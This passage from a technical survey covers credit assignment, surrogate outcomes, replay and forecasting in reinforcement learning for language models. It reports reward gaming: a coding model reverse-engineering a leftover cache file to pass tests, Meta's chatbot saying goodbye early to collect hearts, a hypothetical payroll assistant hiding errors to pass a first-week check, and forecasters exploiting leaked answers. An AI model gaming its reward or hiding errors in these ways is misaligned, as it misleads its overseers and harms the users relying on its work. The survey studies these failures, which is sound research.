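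GRPO's popularity raised the question of whether assigning credit more finely was worth the effort. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that PPO's value network performed poorly. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested the value network on five possible next steps from the same point. For most of training, it ranked the best one first barely more often than chance. Yet by a standard measure, the network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in results, plausibly because it could tell easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help with choosing between steps.

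VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with estimates made by sampling. From each step of a solution, the model writes nine new continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the value of that point. If three of nine succeed before a step and six of nine after it, the step is credited with 0.33. Estimates from nine samples have a standard error of up to 17 percentage points, but they were still more reliable than the network's. With VinePPO, a 1.1-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. These times include writing the continuations.

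Restarting a mathematics solution halfway only requires giving the model the text so far, but a company restarting a coding agent would have to restore its files, databases and running programs. If the outcome took three months to measure, the company would also need to run nine continuations from the restart point, each lasting three months.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that compares actions without restarts. It finds moments when different attempts at a task happened to reach exactly the same situation, compares what the agent did next, and adds the result to the usual GRPO credit.

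In their example, two attempts to buy a product reach the same page of search results. In one, the agent opens the second item, goes back, then opens the first item, which is the right one, and buys it. In the other, the agent moves to the next page and never finds the product. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the purchase, worth 1, comes one step after opening the first item. Opening the first item is then worth 0.9, opening the second is worth 0.73 and moving to the next page is worth 0. This ranking is right, but opening the second item is still worth more than the average of 0.54, so the wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

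Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Task | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| WebShop | 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% |

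The extra calculation took about half a second in a six-minute training round. More than 65% of the situations in ALFWorld came up more than once, partly because untrained agents go round in loops. In a large codebase, though, two attempts will rarely have exactly the same files and history after the first few commands, and without matches GiGPO gives the same credit as GRPO.

Work from the second half of 2026 tries to remove that limitation. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to each turn without repeated situations, fresh continuations or a separately trained value network. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the mix of whole-attempt and single-step credit according to how low a probability the model assigned to each response. Its method had the highest average success rates of those it compared on ALFWorld and WebShop. *AgentOPSD*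 (November 2026) continually estimates the attempt's chance of success and divides the final credit among turns according to how much each one changes that estimate, much as RUDDER did. It beat GRPO on ALFWorld.

Researchers now build on GiGPO. *State2State* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether its own training method still helps when credit is already fine-grained. Zhang counted 56 methods for assigning credit in language models by the end of July 2026, but declined to rank them because they use different models, tasks and computing budgets. Much of the evidence for agents comes from small models in simulated homes and shops, where an attempt takes at most a few dozen steps.

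### Correcting a single turn

When training its next model, Cursor told it what it had done wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one mistake barely affects the final reward. For example, the model may call a tool that doesn't exist, get an error message and carry on with hundreds of valid calls.

To correct this, Cursor goes back to the faulty turn and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a suitable one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model so that its probabilities without the hint move towards those with it. If the model had given the missing tool a 60% chance without the hint and 5% with it, training would push the 60% down towards 5%. This correction applies only to that turn, and the model still receives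 the usual reward for the whole attempt.

The hint gives the model more information than a score can because it identifies both the mistake and a better alternative. Cursor used this method for problems ranging from coding style to communication, but did not separately measure and report how much it helped. The method also requires someone or something to find the faulty turn first. An error message makes this easy when the model calls a missing tool, but there is no such message to identify the edit that caused a wrong payslip.

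Better credit assignment can also help a model learn to cheat faster. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent had removed a feature from a codebase, and the model earned its reward by rebuilding the feature so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered it to recover the signature of a deleted function. Finding that file may well have raised its chance of success more than any other step. GRPO would reinforce that step no more than the ordinary commands around it, but a method like VinePPO would strongly reinforce it as the decisive step, because the result passed the tests.

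## Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

Credit assignment methods divide up a late reward but don't make it arrive sooner. A company that wants to act before the three months are up has to predict the outcome from what it can measure in the first few days. Medical researchers have long used early measurements, called surrogates, in this way. They may judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because it takes years to find out how long patients live.

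### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They use two sets of data. The old data contain people's early measurements and their late outcomes. The new experiment contains early measurements and shows who received the treatment, but the late outcomes haven't happened yet. The method has three steps:

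1. Fit a model to the old data that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

The prediction is called the surrogate index. Suppose old school records show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the graduation rate will rise by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

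Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme that California ran in the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside Riverside's late outcomes and fitted an index to data from three other places. With six quarters of early data, the index predicted a rise of 6.1 points. The programme's effect faded with time, which the index allowed for. Simply extrapolating the average effect over those six quarters, 11.7 points, would have given a far higher estimate than the true nine-year average.

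With only one quarter of data, the index predicted a rise of 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. That estimate was precise but badly wrong. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this can happen because the standard error covers chance variation in the data but not the possibility that the method's assumptions are false.

### When the surrogate rises and the outcome falls

The method needs a randomised experiment, or an equivalent adjustment for differences between the groups, and two assumptions. The surrogacy condition, which Prentice proposed in 1989, requires the early measurements to carry all the treatment's effect on the late outcome. If two people have the same early measurements and background, knowing which of them received the treatment should not help predict their late outcomes. The comparability condition requires the same early measurements to predict the same late outcome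 in both the old data and the new experiment.

Neither dataset records both the treatment and the late outcome, so the company can't use them to test surrogacy.

Suppose the payroll company's only early measurement is whether an edit gets through its first week without complaint. In the old data, 95% of edits that passed were free of faults at three months. Of those that didn't pass, 60% were free of faults at three months, after colleagues had repaired them. The old assistant's edits pass 70% of the time. A new assistant has learned to hide errors, and its edits pass 90% of the time.

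| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that pass the first week | 70% | 90% |
| Fault-free at three months, predicted by the index | 84.5% | 91.5% |
| Fault-free at three months, in fact | 84.5% | 76.5% |

The last figure assumes that the extra 20% of edits pass only because they hide an error, and that a fifth of these are harmless. The index predicts a gain of 7 points, but the company gets a loss of 8. Surrogacy fails because an edit that passed the first week is 95% likely to be sound if the old assistant wrote it, but only about 78% likely if the new one did.

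Using more early measurements can make predictions more accurate. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product. An index fitted to informative advertisements would predict too many sales from those clicks. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error, since people who clicked by mistake soon leave.

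Even a complete set of early measurements can give wrong predictions if something else affects both the measurements and the late outcome. Suppose users with plenty of free time watch ten hours of video a week and 90% of them renew their subscriptions, while busy users watch five hours and 60% renew. Even if viewing has no effect on renewal, a model fitted to this data will associate each extra hour with a 6-point higher renewal rate. If a new algorithm gets everyone to watch an extra hour, the model will predict a 6-point rise in renewals, but the rate will not change. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such errors can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while retention falls. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for data with hidden common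 causes of this kind.

### Two hundred tests at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often a surrogate index would have led Netflix to the right decision. The tests compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with control groups, and each ran for at least 63 days. The late outcome was a user's daily average on some measure over 63 days.

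The researchers used an "auto-surrogate", which predicts a measure from its own early values. For hours watched, for example, the model would predict a user's average over 63 days from the hours watched on each of the first 14 days, with a separate weight for each day. They fitted the weights either to the same users' behaviour before the test or to data from another test in the same part of the product.

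They assumed that Netflix would launch a version if it produced a statistically significant improvement at 63 days. If Netflix had instead used the index after 14 days, 79% of the versions it launched would have met this standard (the precision), and it would have launched 65% of all the versions that met the standard (the recall). It would not have launched any version that did significant harm at 63 days.

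The index and the 63-day result led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time, but a rule of never launching anything would have matched the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The agreement rate, precision and recall together imply that only about 100 of the 1,098 versions qualified for launch. The index would have found about 65 of these, missed 35 and wrongly chosen 17 others.

Zhang and colleagues argue that running shorter tests makes up for the improvements they miss. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find the same number of good versions, and two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. The argument assumes that more tests require few extra resources, that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones, and that the gains from separate launches can be added together.

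The 63-day result is noisy, so some of the index's apparent mistakes may have been correct. A repeat of the 63-day test would also have missed some of the original winners. But the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both figures come from the same users, so some agreement was guaranteed. The study does not cover effects that appear after two months, and it does not show how the index would perform on versions that an algorithm had trained to score well on it.

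### What companies do in practice

Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues wrote up in August 2026 took a similar view of auto-surrogates. They thought that more elaborate predictions often do no better. They also preferred simple predictions because managers want to know why a number moved, and lose trust in a model when they can't find out.

Auto-surrogates sometimes fail. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off several quality rules in its ranking, including one against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Events such as travel bookings may also be too rare in a short test to serve as an early measurement.

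Participants agreed that it is better to learn a surrogate from past experiments than from differences between users, because randomisation removes the influence of factors such as how much free time a user has. But this takes at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and few platforms have enough. The experiments they have are also a biased sample, because teams usually stop a test early if its effect is very large.

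Chance can also create a false relationship between short-run and long-run effects. If the treatment group in one test happens to contain a larger share of enthusiastic users, both its early and its late results will look good. A company that compares many such tests may find that early gains predict late gains even if none of the treatments had any effect. One solution is to split each test's users in half at random, and take the early result from one half and the late result from the other.

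The participants disagreed about how widely a surrogate applies. Most thought that a surrogate learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking, but at least one participant thought that broader measures could work for both. They also disagreed about how often initial excitement over a new feature leads to a wrong decision. One platform throws away the first few days of data, while some participants thought the excitement would rarely change the result.

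Two organisations found that indices fitted to ordinary user data usually led to the same launch decisions as the true long-term results. However, such checks often have too little data to show when an index is wrong. Surrogacy also works poorly for permanent changes, because they keep affecting users after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even if a platform can run only a few.

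### Updating the prediction as results arrive

Between making an early prediction and seeing the full result, a recommender can use partial results, which become more complete every day. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, used partial results to recommend new podcasts at Spotify. The reward was the number of days on which a listener played a show in the 60 days after discovering it, so the show was no longer new by the time Spotify had the full figure.

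Their model estimates, with a margin of uncertainty, how many people return to a show on each of the 60 days. It starts from the typical pattern of older shows, including how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on another. Each day's data then updates the estimates for that day and all later days.

For example, suppose the ten-day and 60-day totals of older shows have a correlation of 0.8, and a new show's ten-day total is one standard deviation above average, based on enough listeners to be reliable. The model would predict a 60-day total 0.8 standard deviations above average, with a remaining uncertainty of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 standard deviations. As full 60-day results come in, the model relies more on them and less on the prediction. Unlike the surrogate index, this method doesn't need the early data to capture the whole effect.

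The algorithm chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling. For each listener, it draws a plausible value for every show from its current estimates and recommends the show with the highest draw, so shows whose value is uncertain still get recommended sometimes. *Impatient Bandits* proves an upper limit on regret that shrinks in proportion to the remaining uncertainty. In the example, the limit would be 40% lower than for an algorithm that ignored early data and had no full results yet.

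The researchers tested the algorithm in simulations that drew on 8.77 million records of real podcast listening. They compared it with three others:

- One waited for the full 60-day result and performed much worse during the first 60 days.
- One used only whether the listener came back on the second day. It kept making poor recommendations however much data it had.
- One saw every 60-day result immediately, which is impossible in practice. It did only slightly better than the new algorithm.

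When the simulation replaced one of its 60 shows every day, the new algorithm had less than half the regret of the two realistic alternatives. But without the patterns from older shows, it did about as badly as waiting, so its success depends on new shows behaving like old ones.

Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The existing system learned only from completed 60-day results, and gave new shows a standard score until those results were available. The new system also used partial results, and ranked shows by its best estimates without deliberate exploration. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation rose by nearly 30%, and the listening that followed over 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows, 60-day listening time per recommendation rose by over 10%, although discoveries fell slightly.

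The gain for new shows is large partly because the existing system had almost no information about them. Still, the test measured real 60-day listening, so it is good evidence that partial results can speed up learning about a late outcome.

### Allowing for effects that the surrogate misses

Long-term off-policy evaluation, the method that Saito and colleagues developed with Spotify, estimates what a new policy would achieve without assuming full surrogacy. It splits the expected late reward into two parts:

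expected late reward = surrogate effect + action effect

The surrogate effect is the part of the late outcome that the early measurements can predict, and the action effect is whatever else in that outcome depends on the action. The surrogacy assumption is that the action effect is always zero.

The method estimates the surrogate effect by reweighting old records. Each weight is a ratio between the two policies. Saito and colleagues base it on how often each policy leads to the recorded early measurements, whereas ordinary importance weights are based on how often each policy takes the recorded action. In the payroll example, edits that pass the first week would get a weight of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the others would get 0.1/0.3, or about 0.3. The variance of these weights is never higher than that of ordinary weights, and is often much lower.

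A second model, fitted to old data, estimates the action effect. The combined estimate is right on average if surrogacy holds, or if the second model correctly predicts the differences between actions that have the same early measurements. With the weights alone, the prediction for the new payroll assistant would again be 91.5%. To correct this, the second model would have to account for the later faults that hidden errors cause. It could learn to do this only if the old assistant had sometimes hidden errors too, and the records distinguished those edits from the rest.

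In artificial data that moderately violated surrogacy, the method's mean squared error was up to 71% lower than that of a surrogate-based estimate. The advantage was smaller in a Spotify test with about four million users and three recommendation policies. The researchers used clicks, likes and other data from the first week to predict streams in the third week. The surrogate-based estimate's error was 11% to 19% higher than the new method's, and the best ordinary reweighting method's error was 9% to 15% higher. Three weeks is also a short time for testing a method meant to predict long-term outcomes.

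### Training a system on the prediction

Netflix's engineers designed the versions that the auto-surrogate evaluated, and podcasters made the shows that Spotify's algorithm ranked. A company could also train a policy with the prediction as its reward. The policy would then produce its own options, and training would reinforce those with the highest predictions.

Choosing the option with the highest predicted quality favours options whose quality has been overestimated. Suppose the true quality of 100 policies varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the predictions have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The highest prediction will be about 3.5 above average, but that policy's true quality will typically be only about 1.8 above average. If the errors are three times as large, the highest prediction will be about 7.9 above average and the policy's true quality about 0.8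 above. In both cases, the company typically gets a worse policy than predicted, but a better one on average than if it had chosen at random.

The result can be worse than random if some actions raise the prediction but harm the outcome. In the payroll example, an honest edit that fails its first week has a 60% chance of being sound after repairs, and the index predicts this correctly. If the assistant hides the error so that the edit passes, the predicted chance rises to 95% but the real chance falls to 20%. Training on the index would reward the assistant for hiding the error. The old data accurately described edits by an assistant that had no reason to hide errors, but training on the index creates such a reason.

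A participant in the workshop gave a similar example. A company notices that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

The company could refit the index to the new policy's late results, but it would probably have replaced that policy too by the time those results arrived. AI judges that learn from replays of past events have the same weakness if a new policy behaves in ways the replays don't cover.

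Some evidence suggests that training on a surrogate can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to learn which customers should get discounts to increase long-term retention and revenue. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the results were similar to those of a policy learned from the true long-term outcomes, although the comparison had too little data to rule out a substantial difference. A policy that only decides who gets a discount also has few ways to game its reward compared with a language model, which can write anything.

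Meta trained a language model on an early signal, users' heart reactions, partly because these correlated with retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on the company's chatbot. Users whose first-day feedback ratio for hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

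This model worked well for evaluation. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained to get hearts. The researchers then used the model as one of three rewards in training, alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested the results on real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
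|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too early, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

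The number of hearts did increase, so the reward model had predicted the early signal correctly. The evidence that hearts lead to retention was weaker. Han and colleagues had found that users who gave more hearts were more likely to stay, but those users may simply have liked the chatbot more to begin with. The reported results for the trained chatbots cover hearts, helpfulness and safety, but not whether more users came back.

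Even if hearts caused people to stay, the effect would be tiny. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase adds about 0.03 percentage points. If every 10 points raised the odds of retention by 8%, this increase would raise them by about 0.02%. If half of users normally stay, the standard rule for A/B tests implies that Meta would need more than a billion users in each group to detect this rise. A much smaller test could detect a large fall in retention caused by premature goodbyes.

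Han and colleagues tried different weights to limit the gaming and found no repeated goodbyes at 0.1. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness model gives the reply a high score. The chatbot could then earn that reward for saying goodbye to someone who was leaving, but not for cutting a conversation short.

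## Replaying games and using past events to avoid the wait

In some settings a developer can get the real long-term outcome without waiting for it or predicting it. The developer can save the state of the world and run it forward faster than real time. The payroll company, for example, could copy its program and employee records to a test machine, apply an edit and run the next three monthly payrolls in an afternoon. A developer can also use events that have already happened. If a language model's training data ends in June, the data doesn't include the result of a July election, so in December a developer can ask the model to forecast the result and score the answer immediately.

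### Playing a saved game to the end

Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tried replay in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build rival civilisations. Freeciv shows every player a running score based on factors such as population and technology. The score predicts later success poorly because investments take many turns to produce benefits.

To find out what a position was worth, the researchers restored the saved game, had Freeciv's built-in computer players finish it eight times with different random seeds, and averaged the final scores. They then compared pairs of positions from different games, leaving out pairs whose results were too close to rule out chance. In 26% of the remaining pairs, which they call scoreboard traps, the position with the higher current score had the lower average final score. Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth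 of the game and 8% in the last tenth.

All eight strategy games examined had traps, as judged by each game's visible measure of who is ahead. The rate was 8% in backgammon, 16% in chess, 39% in Go on a small board and 68% in Othello, where a single move can flip many discs. These rates depend partly on who plays the games to the end, and in several games the players were deliberately weak programs.

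Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) to judge which of two Freeciv positions would end better, using 10,800 pairs with known results. It was right on 77.5% of traps from new games. Language models without this training, including GPT-6 Astra, were right on 26% to 34%, which is worse than guessing. They mostly favoured the position with the higher current score, and on ordinary pairs they were right 77% to 82% of the time, against 88% for the trained judge. Warning the larger models that the score could mislead raised their accuracy on traps to only 32% to 38%. Under a different set of Freeciv rules, the trained judge got only 59% of traps right, and its lead over GPT-6 Astra was within the margin of error.

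The most informative experiment changed only the source of the labels. Two copies of the judge trained on the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels from the replayed results and the other with labels from the preferences of a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first got 61.0% of traps right and the second 39.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol itself got 33%, so the second copy had mostly learned to make the same mistake. Each copy was trained only once, but the gap is large. It is fairly direct evidence that a judge can learn something from real late outcomes that it can't learn from a capable evaluator looking at the present.

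### The judge as a reward

To compute a reward, Liu and colleagues had the judge compare the current position with four reference positions whose final scores they knew. Suppose those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives the current position an average 55% chance of beating them. The position's value is then 55% of the way from 10 to 40, or 26.5. Actions get credit when this value rises, much as in potential-based shaping, and the real final score is used to correct the total at the end.

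An 8-billion-parameter agent trained in four phases, on games with 20 turns left, then 40, then 80, and finally the full 120. The table shows how much its final score improved in each phase, averaged over three training runs.

| Turns left | End-of-game score as reward | Current score as reward | Judge as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
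| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

With 80 turns left, training with the judge beat both alternatives in all three runs. Some of that lead may reflect catching up, because each agent continued from its own previous phase, in which the agent trained with the judge had gained only half as much as the one trained on the end-of-game score.

Early in a full game, between turns 10 and 29, the judge's values had a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with the final scores, compared with about 0.35 for the current score. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried mixed rewards, which used the current or end-of-game score at first and switched to the judge around turn 35. These gained slightly more than 5 points in the last phase.

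After all four phases, though, the rewards had produced almost equally good players. The agent trained with the best mixed reward averaged 23.35 in full games, against 23.21 for the end-of-game reward and 23.29 for the current score. The agent trained with the judge alone averaged 21.30, and its civilisation was destroyed in about 10% of games, more than twice as often as with either simple reward. All of these agents were far better than the untrained model, which scored 7.38. A developer who only wanted a good Freeciv player could therefore have skipped the replays.

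It is also not obvious why the judge helped in the middle of the game. In the agents' own full-length games, the current score ranked positions better than the judge did at every stage, including the stage where training on the score achieved the least. Liu and colleagues' data suggest that the judge helped by adding information the score lacked, and it added the most in the 80-turn phase.

The study provides evidence about misleading proxies but doesn't test deliberate gaming, because the current score was misleading even though no one manipulated it. The late outcome was also the same Freeciv score, read at turn 120, so replaying could not have revealed a flaw in how Freeciv calculates it. Replayed outcomes can also be gamed if the agent can set up situations that can be exploited during the replay, as happened in the MONA loan experiment.

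### Forecasting events that have already happened

For past events, the model gives a probability p that something happened, and the reward compares it with the result y, which is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't:

reward = −(p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Answering 70% gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 100%, so the model does best by giving the true probability. A persuasive explanation doesn't improve the score, because the formula uses only the stated probability and the outcome.

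In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date before betting closed and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They then added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

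| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made the small model more accurate than o1, a much larger model, but the market was still well ahead of both.

Standard GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step, which Cursor left out, can teach overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half of the model's attempts answer 80% while the other half answer 100%. If the event happens, the answers of 100% score 0.02 above the group's average. If it doesn't, they score 0.18 below. Their average advantage is 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.18 = −0.02, so training should discourage them. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the two advantages to +1 and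 −1, which makes the average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so training should encourage them instead. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, and 8% were without it.

Work in 2026 extended the method to larger models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) paired 5,120 questions generated from news with a logarithmic reward that punishes confident mistakes more severely. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error halved, to 0.104. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from the forecasting company Mantic, describes training on about 10,000 questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b improved from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores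 100. That put it marginally ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The gain was 7 points with research prepared for each question and Mantic's forecasting tools, and 3 points without them.

In all of these studies, the model worked from evidence that someone else had gathered. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead let the model search a dated news archive itself, and had it forecast each event on several dates. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, or about four for each late outcome. On a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, the model improved from 0.731 to 0.626. With one date per event, it reached only 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

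To see what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave several models the articles it had found before training and the ones it found after. The articles found after training reduced the models' errors by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version's error was about 0.06 lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities rather than at finding evidence.

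Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But the better calibration did not make its forecasts useful, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers had excluded those for which market prices implied a nearly certain outcome, but market prices still scored 0.189 on the remaining questions.

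A single outcome is also a noisy training signal, because a sensible forecast of 80% looks wrong one time in five. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a model on one realised outcome can teach it reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

### When the answer leaks

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. Many researchers have relied on search engines' date filters to ensure this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on almost 400 resolved questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

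One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages carried the wrong date. Omissions can also be informative. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war suggests that none had happened by then.

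El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer. A model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks or the answer itself. Partial leaks also distort the score. Suppose an event happened and a forecast made without leaks would have been 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive the general rule that half of the leaked signal produces three quarters of the full distortion.

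Leaks make a model look better than it is in an evaluation, and in training they also change what it learns. A model that searches for its own evidence earns more reward for queries that bring up leaked answers, and for trusting pages that describe the future with unusual certainty. Neither habit will help it predict events that haven't happened yet. This is a form of gaming, even though the outcome used for scoring is accurate.

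Answers can also leak without search. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows the answer is being graded in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the Queen would have turned 100 in 2026. One training question can also help answer another, since a question about who will win an election reveals something about who won the primaries. Turtel and colleagues showed their first model each question only once, in date order, because going over the data again taught it the answers.

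Leaks are hard to detect. A common check is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only events that none of them could have seen. Four of the five still looked contaminated, because models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff. They prove that scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage, and recommend comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

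A fixed archive is safer than a date filter. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays the news of early 2026 to test AI agents, uses a fixed archive because date filters in commercial search tools let later information through. Its search also runs on a model that finished training in mid-2025, so later events can't influence the ranking of results. But an archive holds only what somebody collected. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a compromise that takes up to half of each set of search results from the live web, after screening.

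The surest protection against leaked results is to have models forecast events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast events due to resolve the next day, stored the attempts, and trained on them once the results came in. All three models they tried improved their forecasts over successive rounds. However, a one-day wait limits training to questions that can be settled in a day.

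### What has to be true of the world

A developer can score any forecast of a past event against the same result because the forecast could not have changed it. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model, and its method depends on this. Using past events also makes training safer, since a policy can't earn reward by influencing an event that is already over. A live forecaster could have an incentive to influence events if people acted on its predictions. For example, a widely believed forecast that a bank will fail might cause the withdrawals that make it fail.

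When an action does affect the result, the record shows only what followed the action someone took. Suppose a shop cut a price by 10% last March and sold 500 units. A developer can use this to score a forecast of sales at the lower price, but not a proposal to keep the old price. Reweighting old records can help if the shop sometimes chose differently in similar conditions, but most major business decisions happen only once.

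Advice and persuasion have the same problem. If a chatbot encouraged a user to leave a job and the user did, nobody knows what would have happened if the chatbot had urged caution. The developer cannot restore the user to their state before the conversation and try again, and can only simulate the user's future, as in the shopping experiments with simulated hindsight. That simulation is another prediction that can be wrong.

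Replay allows for actions that change the result, but the developer must be able to save everything that matters, run it faster than real time, and find something realistic to play everyone else's part. Freeciv meets all three requirements, although its built-in players only approximate whoever would really have finished the game. The payroll program meets them in part. The test machine can calculate three months of payslips in an afternoon, which would expose the edit that pays people the wrong amount. But it can't show whether a colleague will misunderstand the new code in week six, or how the edit will handle a tax rule the government hasn't announced.

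## Recommenders and chatbots judged by whether users return

A company can't use a replay to find out whether a person will return to a video app or a chatbot, so it has to either wait or predict the answer from earlier behaviour. Many companies do one or the other because they care more about retention (whether a user returns within a stated period, such as a day or a week) than about any single click.

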